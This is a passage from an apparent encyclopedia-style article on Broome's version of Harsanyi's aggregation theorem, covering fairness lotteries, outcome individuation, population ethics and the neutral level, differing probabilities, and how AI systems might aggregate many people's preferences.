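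This is partly a dispute about a word, but the extra term has consequences that many prioritarians will dislike. Suppose Ann can have a wellbeing of 4 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 0, and Bob's wellbeing stays the same whatever happens. If Bob is at 0, the gamble is better, by 4.5 to 4. If Bob is at 9, the certain 4 is better, by 25 to 22.5. So whether the gamble is better depends on how well off Bob is, even though it affects only Ann. Prioritarians usually say they care about how badly off people are, not about how they compare with others.

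### Broome's account of fairness

Broome agrees with Diamond that a lottery can be better than giving the kidney to someone outright. He had already argued in *Selecting people randomly* (Broome 1984) that a utilitarian approach doesn't adequately explain when fairness calls for random selection. But he denies that Diamond's case refutes expected utility theory. He replies that losing after a fair lottery is a different outcome from losing without one, a difference the first table in this section leaves out. If an outcome has an overall utility of 1 when the loser had a fair chance and 0.9 when he had none, the coin toss has an expected utility of 1 and giving the kidney to Ann has 0.9, so ranking the toss higher violates no axiom.

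Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, sets out Broome's answer to why the chance should matter to someone who loses. It starts from claims. A claim is a duty owed to the candidate herself, unlike other reasons for giving her something. If Ann is a surgeon, the patients she could save are a reason to give her the kidney, but they don't strengthen *her* claim to it. Fairness requires that claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength.

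Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. If Ann and Bob have equal claims and neither gets the kidney, they have been treated perfectly fairly. But claims also ought to be satisfied, and this separate requirement usually outweighs the fairness of letting a kidney go to waste. A lottery is a compromise. It satisfies only one claim, which is unfair, but it gives each person an equal chance as a substitute for an equal share. It is therefore less fair than withholding the kidney but fairer than simply giving it to Ann. Piller gives the example of children who would rather miss an outing than see a sibling win the toss to choose it. On Broome's theory, missing the outing would indeed be fairer, whether or not the children are right to put fairness first.

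If Ann's claim were twice as strong as Bob's, her chance should be two thirds and his one third. Critics have objected that such weights are nearly impossible to calculate, but Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, defends weighted lotteries. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects that fairness itself sometimes requires satisfying claims, not only treating them alike. The reply to Diamond can withstand both objections, since it needs only the judgement that an outcome is better if the loser had a fair chance.

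### Why unfairness must be a harm

Describing outcomes more finely protects expected utility theory but makes the principle of personal good harder to defend. Suppose a doctor will give the kidney to whichever patient she likes more, and on the available evidence Ann and Bob are equally likely to be her favourite. Each has an even chance of the kidney, as with a coin toss. If wellbeing depends only on who gets the kidney, favouritism and a coin toss are equally good for each patient, so the principle implies that favouritism is no worse.

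Spiekermann argues in *Good Reasons for Losers* that losers are owed a reason to accept the result, and that equal chances beforehand are not enough unless the result could also easily have gone the other way. A coin toss meets this condition, but the doctor's method may not if the doctor's affections were settled long ago, even if nobody knew what they were.

Broome also replies that unfairness harms the person treated unfairly. If being passed over unfairly lowers Bob's wellbeing by 0.1, favouritism leads to (1, −0.1) or (−0.1, 1), and each person's expected wellbeing is 0.45 instead of 0.5. The coin toss is then better for both, as the principle requires if the toss is to be better overall.

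The same move can reconcile egalitarians with the principle in the case of G and H. If having 1 when someone else has 2 is unfair, and the unfairness lowers the worse-off person's wellbeing by 0.2, then H gives each person an even chance of 2 or 0.8, so G is better for everyone. An egalitarian can reject this move only by holding that inequality makes things worse without being worse for anybody.

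Another way to make the lottery good for people is to treat a chance as valuable in itself. If a half chance of a kidney is worth 0.7 of a kidney to each person, a coin toss is worth 1.4 kidneys in total, while giving the kidney to Ann is worth 1. This abandons expected utility theory for *personal* good, unless we count the chance as part of the outcomes. The lottery's advantage also depends on people's attitudes to risk. If they are so risk-averse that a half chance is worth only a quarter of a kidney to each, the total is 0.5, and the lottery is worse than giving the kidney to Ann.

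### How finely to describe outcomes

If we may always describe outcomes more finely, the axioms seem to rule out nothing. We could add to every outcome the name of the prospect that led to it. No outcome would then occur in two prospects, and any pattern of preferences would be consistent.

Broome calls for a limit on when outcomes can be counted as different, using the example of a man named Maurice. As Mamou (2018) recounts in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences seem intransitive. Maurice replies that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, so it is a different outcome from staying home when he could have gone to Rome. If this kind of explanation always works, nobody's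 preferences are ever intransitive.

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An alternative is to allow every distinction but require indifference between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference. Either way, Maurice's defence succeeds only if looking like a coward is a good reason to prefer one way of staying home to the other. In the kidney case, how the coin landed is no reason to prefer one outcome to another, but whether Bob had a fair chance plausibly is.

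The test gives the axioms content, but that content depends on judgements about what matters. Followers of David Hume, who hold that any consistent preferences are rational, can't accept this. The philosopher James Dreier suggests on their behalf that we ask Maurice whether he cares about the comparison with mountaineering. Mamou argues that this gets some cases wrong, and that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent. But these replies are about preferences. When the ranking is of goodness, what Maurice cares about doesn't settle which differences count, so some evaluative judgement is needed anyway.

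### Fair losses in impossible combinations

The rectangular field assumption raises a more technical difficulty. If one of Bob's possible outcomes is "loses after a 50% chance of winning", the assumption requires a prospect in which he has this outcome in every state of nature. But if Bob loses in every state, he never had a 50% chance of winning. Inequality creates the same problem within a single state, because Bob's outcome "has 1 while Ann has 2" can't be combined with an outcome in which Ann has 1.

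Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's appeal to merely possible situations doesn't help, because these combinations are impossible. Returning to Harsanyi's version of the theorem, which doesn't use the grid of people and states, doesn't help either. In Greaves's statement of that version, the rankings cover every probability distribution over outcomes, including the one that gives a "fair loss" for certain.

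One repair is to fill the grid with levels of wellbeing instead of histories. If a fair loss leaves Bob at 0 and an unfair one at −0.1, we can easily imagine a prospect that gives him 0 in every state, since he could be at that level for reasons unrelated to lotteries. The repair works only if fairness matters solely through its effect on people's wellbeing. Broome therefore needs his claim that unfairness is a harm both for this repair and to explain what is wrong with favouritism.

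Hedonists cannot give this reply, because if wellbeing is pleasure and Bob dies without learning that there was a kidney, the unfairness did him no harm. The reply also implies that if the hospital destroys the kidney it had promised to Ann, Bob's wellbeing rises from −0.1 to 0, because now nobody has been favoured over him. It would be strange to tell Bob that he is better off because Ann will die too. Broome can answer that this benefit is tiny next to Ann's loss, but someone who finds it absurd to call it a benefit at all has a reason to reject the principle of personal good.

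### Deciding with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, attack the principle as it applies to prospects. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger named Teresa helps them. She can give both of them one of two medicines:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe medicine | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) |
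| Risky medicine | (1, 0.65) | (0.65, 1) |

The numbers are utilities, with 1 for full sight, 0.8 for a considerable impairment and 0.65 for a severe one. The states are equally likely, so the risky medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each child and is better for both. The principle of personal good therefore favours it.

But Teresa is an egalitarian. If she knew that Adam would be the lucky one, she would choose the safe medicine, because she thinks sparing Bill a severe impairment matters more than giving Adam full sight. If she knew that Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose the safe medicine for Adam's sake. So she already knows that she would choose it if she had full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that it would be irrational to choose the risky medicine merely because she lacks that information. Their argument needs only part of expected utility theory,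 the principle that if one would rightly rank two options the same way in every state, one should rank them that way now.

Teresa might want to tell each child that she took the gamble for his sake, as a guardian responsible only for him would have done. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardians would agree only because they were ignorant. With full information, one would favour the risky medicine and the other would oppose it. Their argument doesn't apply if only one child is affected, or if both are sure to share the same fate, because which medicine is better then depends on the state.

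They also consider whether a fair chance makes the severe impairment less unfair. If it does, Teresa should compare two impaired children with one sighted child and one severely impaired child *who had an equal chance of full sight*, and she might reasonably choose the risky medicine. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, also look for a way to count fair chances when assessing final outcomes.

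Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's practical example is breast cancer screening. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49, having judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have greatly helped the few women with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials should give these women extra weight, and so should not treat a small expected benefit to everyone as decisive.

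A defender of the theorem can reverse the argument, starting from the claim that the risky medicine is better overall because it is better for each child. It follows that (0.8, 0.8) can't be better than both (1, 0.65) and (0.65, 1). The utilities already reflect how much worse a severe impairment is, since they come from judgements about which risks are worth taking for a child's sake. Defenders will therefore deny Teresa's premise, which is an egalitarian judgement about known outcomes. But the premise is plausible, and many people will be more confident of it than of a principle about prospects.

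Whether a prospect is better for someone can also depend on how we pick that person out. The risky medicine is better for Adam and better for Bill, but it is worse for *the child who will end up worse off*, who is certain to get 0.65. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incomplete until we decide which ways of picking people out are relevant. If a prospect only has to be better for each person under some way of picking them out, the principle amounts to a version of utilitarianism. The more promising reading requires the prospect to be better under every way of picking them out. The principle would then not require Teresa to choose the risky medicine. It would also not rank G and H as equally good, because the person who ends up worse off in H is certain to get 1 there and has an even chance of 2 in G. The proof that overall good is separable across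 people relies on comparisons of this kind.

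## Changing populations, differing beliefs and AI systems

Every comparison so far has had the same people on both sides, but many decisions affect who will exist. If safer roads save a young woman's life, she may have children, who may have children of their own. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, notes that the total wellbeing of these descendants usually far exceeds that of the people saved, yet economists routinely ignore it when they put a value on road safety.

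*Weighing Lives* (2004) extends the theorem to such cases. It ranks distributions of lifetime wellbeing (how good a person's life is as a whole), with a blank for anyone who never exists. In (5, 5, –), for example, two people have lives at level 5 and a third possible person is never born.

### Lives and people

Broome distinguishes two kinds of separability. *Separability of lives* means that we can value each person's life without looking at anyone else's, and that these values together determine how good the distribution is. In *The value of living longer*, Broome derives it from the principle of personal good. If overall good depends only on how well off each person is, we can first work out each person's lifetime wellbeing and then combine the results, though not necessarily by adding them. Even the formula that penalises the gap between the best-off and the worst-off satisfies separability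 of lives, because it uses only each person's level of wellbeing.

*Separability of people* is stronger because it also covers who exists. It requires that the value of adding someone doesn't depend on how many other people there are or how well off they are. The principle of personal good can't establish this, since it compares alternatives with the same people. The neutral level is the lifetime wellbeing at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. The chapter *Separability of People* explains that people are separable exactly when this level is the same in all contexts.

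Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, violates separability between people. Adding a person with wellbeing 5 raises the average if everyone else is at 4 and lowers it if everyone else is at 6. So on this view, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Broome rejects the average view, along with views on which the value of an extra person depends on how many people already exist.

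The disagreement may matter less in practice than in theory. If a billion people have an average wellbeing of 5, adding one person at level w changes the average by almost exactly (w − 5) divided by a billion. For small changes, the average view therefore ranks options much as a sum with a neutral level of 5 would. Tarsney and Thomas argue in *Non Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the real world may be populous enough for such results to matter, so that practical arguments that assume separability may succeed even if separability is false.

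### The neutral level

Suppose the neutral level, ν, is 2, and we want to compare three people at 5 with two people at 6. Adding a third person at level 2 to the smaller group makes it neither better nor worse, so (6, 6, –) is exactly as good as (6, 6, 2). Both groups now have three members, and impartiality lets us ignore who they are. The ordinary sum for a fixed population then favours the larger group, by 15 to 14. We get the same answer if we subtract the neutral level from each person's wellbeing and add up what is left:

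V = (w₁ − ν) + (w₂ − ν) + … = Σ(wᵢ − ν)

When ν is 2, three people at 5 score 9 and two people at 6 score 8, so the larger group is better. This ranking depends on ν, because raising it to 4 would change the scores to 3 and 4 and make the smaller group better.

Broome calls this the standardized total principle, and many others call it critical-level utilitarianism. According to *The Standardized Total Principle* (2004), another chapter of the book, it is total utilitarianism, understood in the only way that makes good sense. Utility scales have no zero of their own, so the neutral level supplies one.

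The neutral level can differ from the level at which a life stops being worth continuing. In a review of *Weighing Lives*, Cullity (2005) thinks this distinction softens what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. With a neutral level of 2, a million people at 100 score 98 million, but a billion people at 2.1 score 100 million. If a life at 2 is already fairly good, it is easier to accept that the larger population is better.

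But raising the neutral level makes a second problem worse. With the neutral level at 2, a thousand people in agony at −98 score −100,000, while two million people at 1.9 score −200,000, so the second population counts as worse. This is harder to believe the better a life at 1.9 is.

Subtracting ν also gives value to longevity. Suppose two people are alive at every moment of an 80-year period, and each year of life adds 1 to a person's wellbeing. The period could contain two lives of 80 years or four lives of 40. Total wellbeing is 160 either way, but with a neutral level of 20, the long lives score 120 in total and the short ones 80. Broome argues in *Population, separability, and discounting* that the usual economic formula for discounting the future is based on the plain total, and so treats extending a life as no better than replacing one person with another.

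### Is adding people neutral?

Most people think that adding a person is neutral over a wide range of levels of wellbeing, not just at one level, though it isn't neutral if the person would suffer terribly. Jan Narveson's slogan, which Broome quotes, is that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". Broome shares this intuition but argues that we must give it up.

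Take three distributions, in a version by Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, and suppose that levels 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range:

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | – |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

"Neutral" can't mean that adding Cain leaves the world equally good. If it did, (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, 3) would both be as good as A, and therefore as good as each other. But (3, 4, 3) is better than (3, 4, 1), because it is better for Cain and worse for nobody.

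Perhaps adding Cain makes the world neither better, worse nor equally good, as when two careers are too different to rank. Then B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because Cain gains 2, Eve loses only 1, and the result is more equal, so C is not worse than A. Yet the move from A to C only harms Eve, which is bad, and adds Cain, which is supposed to be neutral, so the overall change should be bad. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it offsets the harm to Eve.

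Greedy neutrality would greatly affect how we evaluate climate change. Broome expects climate change to kill tens of millions of people and to change the size of the population for centuries. If there is a wide neutral range, the change in population could cancel out the badness of the deaths, so that climate change would be neither good nor bad. Broome finds this absurd. But giving up the neutral range is uncomfortable too, because the effect on population then counts for or against climate change and might outweigh the deaths. He suggests that part of the intuition may still hold as a claim about responsibility. A couple may do nothing wrong by remaining childless, even if having a child would make the world better.

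Cullity shows that rejecting addition doesn't avoid greediness, using an example that doesn't require adding up anyone's wellbeing. The example compares F = (10, 1, –), G = (1, –, 10) and H = (–, 10, 1), with a neutral range from 1 to 10. Only the first person exists in both F and G, and she is better off in F. If everything else is neutral, F is better than G. By the same reasoning, G is better than H, and H is better than F.

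Rabinowicz defends the neutral range. One of Broome's objections is that the edges of the range must be vague, and that this vagueness means nothing can be definitely neither better, worse nor equal. Rabinowicz replies that this relies on a principle few philosophers accept: if it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another, it must also be indeterminate whether the second is better than the first. A defender can respond to the greediness objection by denying that "neither better nor worse" means "adds nothing". If Cain's existence can't be weighed precisely against other goods, it is less surprising that it can't be weighed against Eve's loss. This makes the view consistent but no more useful for judging climate policy.

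Broome's own view doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because he thinks the neutral level is vague. Suppose it could be anywhere from 0 to 10. Then (10, 10, 1, –) is not determinately worse than (10, 10, 5, 5), because it scores lower if the level is 0 (21 against 30) but higher if the level is 10 (−9 against −10). According to Cullity, Broome accepts that any view will be somewhat counterintuitive and looks for the least implausible compromise.

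### Impartiality between lives

*Weighing Lives* compares different people's wellbeing on a single scale for lives. A life is exactly as good for Ann as the same life would be for Bob. Impartiality is a further assumption.

The philosopher Richard Bradley examined this part of the book in *Impartiality in 'Weighing Lives'* (2007). In the interview *John Broome* (2021), Bradley and Fleurbaey ask in what sense a ranking of lives is *personal* if it is the same for everyone. They also point out that comparing lives in this way requires describing them in full, perhaps including the person's character and values. Ann would then have to live Bob's life as someone very like Bob, and Broome concedes that one person usually couldn't live another's life.

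Broome replies that the ranking is personal because it concerns what is good for whoever lives the life. He adds that we can't ignore who lives which life, because the theorem depends on it. We can only establish that two gambles are equally good for everyone, as with G and H in the previous section, by following each person from one state of nature to another. So identities matter for the proof even though they don't matter for how good the outcomes are. This is consistent, but someone who doubts that Ann could have lived Bob's life has less reason to accept the single scale.

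### When people disagree about probabilities

The theorem also assumes that everyone's prospects use the same probabilities. To see why, suppose Ann and Bob can make a bet about tomorrow's weather, with these effects on their wellbeing:

| | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| No rain | −2 | +1 | −1 |

Ann is 90% sure that it will rain, and Bob is 90% sure that it won't. They can make a bet in which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 2. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so both prefer to bet. The Pareto principle therefore implies that betting is better, even though it lowers the total by 1 whatever the weather.

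A much smaller disagreement can cause the same problem. Suppose Ann puts the chance of rain at 60% and Bob puts it at 50%. If rain gives Ann +44 and Bob −46, and dry weather gives Ann −56 and Bob +54, each expects to gain 4, but their total falls by 2 whether or not it rains.

Mongin (2017) calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". Ann and Bob agree on what to do, but only because they disagree about the facts. He argues that the Pareto principle is far too broad, because it treats this case like one in which people agree for the same reasons.

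Differing beliefs are a worse problem for Harsanyi than for Broome. Harsanyi's other premises imply that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Real people don't, so at least one of those premises is false. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise this problem because it threatens any use of the theorem, not only its use in defence of utilitarianism.

Broome concludes that the theorem should be about good. Whoever evaluates the bet must use her own probabilities to work out how good it is for Ann, for Bob and overall. If she thinks the chance of rain is p, the bet is worth 3p − 2 to Ann and 1 − 3p to Bob. It is good for Ann only if p is above two thirds, and good for Bob only if p is below one third. No evaluator can think it is good for both, so the principle of personal good never implies that taking the bet is better.

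This leaves the question of which probabilities the evaluator should use. Broome says they should fit the evidence, but he admits that evidence rarely settles them completely and that he doesn't know what to do about the rest. Two careful evaluators could therefore accept all his premises, agree about everyone's wellbeing in every outcome, and still disagree about which policy is better.

Someone who wants to keep preferences could apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes. Broome once argued for this "ex post" approach, since democracy may require respect for what people want without requiring respect for their beliefs. But he later raised the difficulty that preferences about apparent outcomes can also depend on beliefs. In an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, a refreshing swim with friends seems to be an outcome, but whether I want it depends on how likely I think I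 am to get cramp, and how bad cramp is depends on how likely I am to drown. Only preferences about complete descriptions of the world might be free of such beliefs, and nobody has many preferences of that kind.

Economists have tried several other repairs. Peitler and Schlag (2024) survey them in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* and divide them into those that weaken the Pareto principle and those that weaken the requirements of rationality. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) made a proposal of the first kind, which applies the Pareto principle only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. The social probability is then an average of the individual ones. If Ann and Bob have equal weight, the average chance of rain in the first bet is 50%, and at that probability the bet gives each of them an expected loss of 0.5.

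People may also be unsure what they want. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, keep probabilities fixed but give each person a set of utility functions. A person ranks one prospect at least as high as another only if all her functions do. Kurata and Nakamura add a rule that if nobody considers A at least as good as B, society shouldn't either. It follows that whichever function we pick from each person's set, society's set must include some weighted sum of those functions, so a planner can't ignore some of a person's functions because they are inconvenient.

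### AI systems that act for many people

Some AI researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem, in its original form about preferences, to ask how a machine should act for several people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. He presents Harsanyi's weighted sum as a starting point for machines that serve many people.

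Andrew Critch's *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) concerns people with different beliefs who build a machine together. Critch keeps the Pareto principle and uses each person's own beliefs to judge how good the machine's plan is for them. He proves that the weights must then shift towards whoever predicts the machine's observations better. For example, if Ann and Bob start with equal weights, and she gives rain a probability of 90% while he gives it 10%, her weight becomes nine times his if it rains.

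The machine would take bets that an evaluator using Broome's approach would refuse. This is reasonable if the aim is a contract that both people will sign, since each expects to gain from it, but it is much less attractive as an account of what is good for them. Bob would lose most of his influence because he was wrong about the weather, even though his wellbeing matters as much as before.

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) draws on proofs in population ethics that no ranking of populations satisfies all of several plausible conditions. Eckersley concludes that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise a single, precise objective, and he recommends explicitly uncertain objectives instead. A vague neutral level would be one source of such uncertainty.

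Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang show that when users have different preferences, standard training methods can produce a model whose average utility for users is far below the best achievable. These choices show which answer a person prefers, but they may reveal little about how much the difference matters to that person.

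Peitler and Schlag give an example of this from the economist David Pearce. Four out of five children prefer x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to y, which gives each of them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure and x would not. A count of preferences favours x by four to one.

Broome's theorem requires a measure of what is good for each person. Choices can't supply this measure, because people can choose badly. To use the theorem, an AI system would also need a common scale for comparing people's good. Suppose option X gives Ann 10 and Bob 0, and option Y gives Ann 4 and Bob 5. X wins by 10 to 9. If we double the numbers on Bob's scale, which represents his ranking of gambles just as well, Y wins by 14 to 10. Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that some weights exist, but it doesn't determine them.

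One proposal is to give everyone's scale the same length, with 0 for the person's worst option and 1 for the best. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule from conditions that include the Pareto principle and equal treatment. In one version, the end points come from the options currently available. X and Y then tie, because each is best for one person and worst for the other. But if a third option becomes available that gives Ann 4 and Bob 20, Bob's score for Y falls from 1 to 0.25, and X beats Y by 1 to 0.25, even though nothing about X or Y has changed.

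The other version takes the end points from everything that could happen in a given setting, whether or not it is available now. This resolves the case of the sick child. If the scales cover only x and y, x scores 4 and y scores 1, so the child dies and the others get one more toy each. Once the scales include the possible death of each of the other children, losing one toy barely lowers their scores, and y scores nearly 5 while x scores 4.

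Even the wider version assumes that the distance from worst to best is equally important for everyone. If, in some setting, nothing worse than boredom could happen to Ann while Bob could be tortured, the rule gives the whole range of her possible outcomes the same weight as his.
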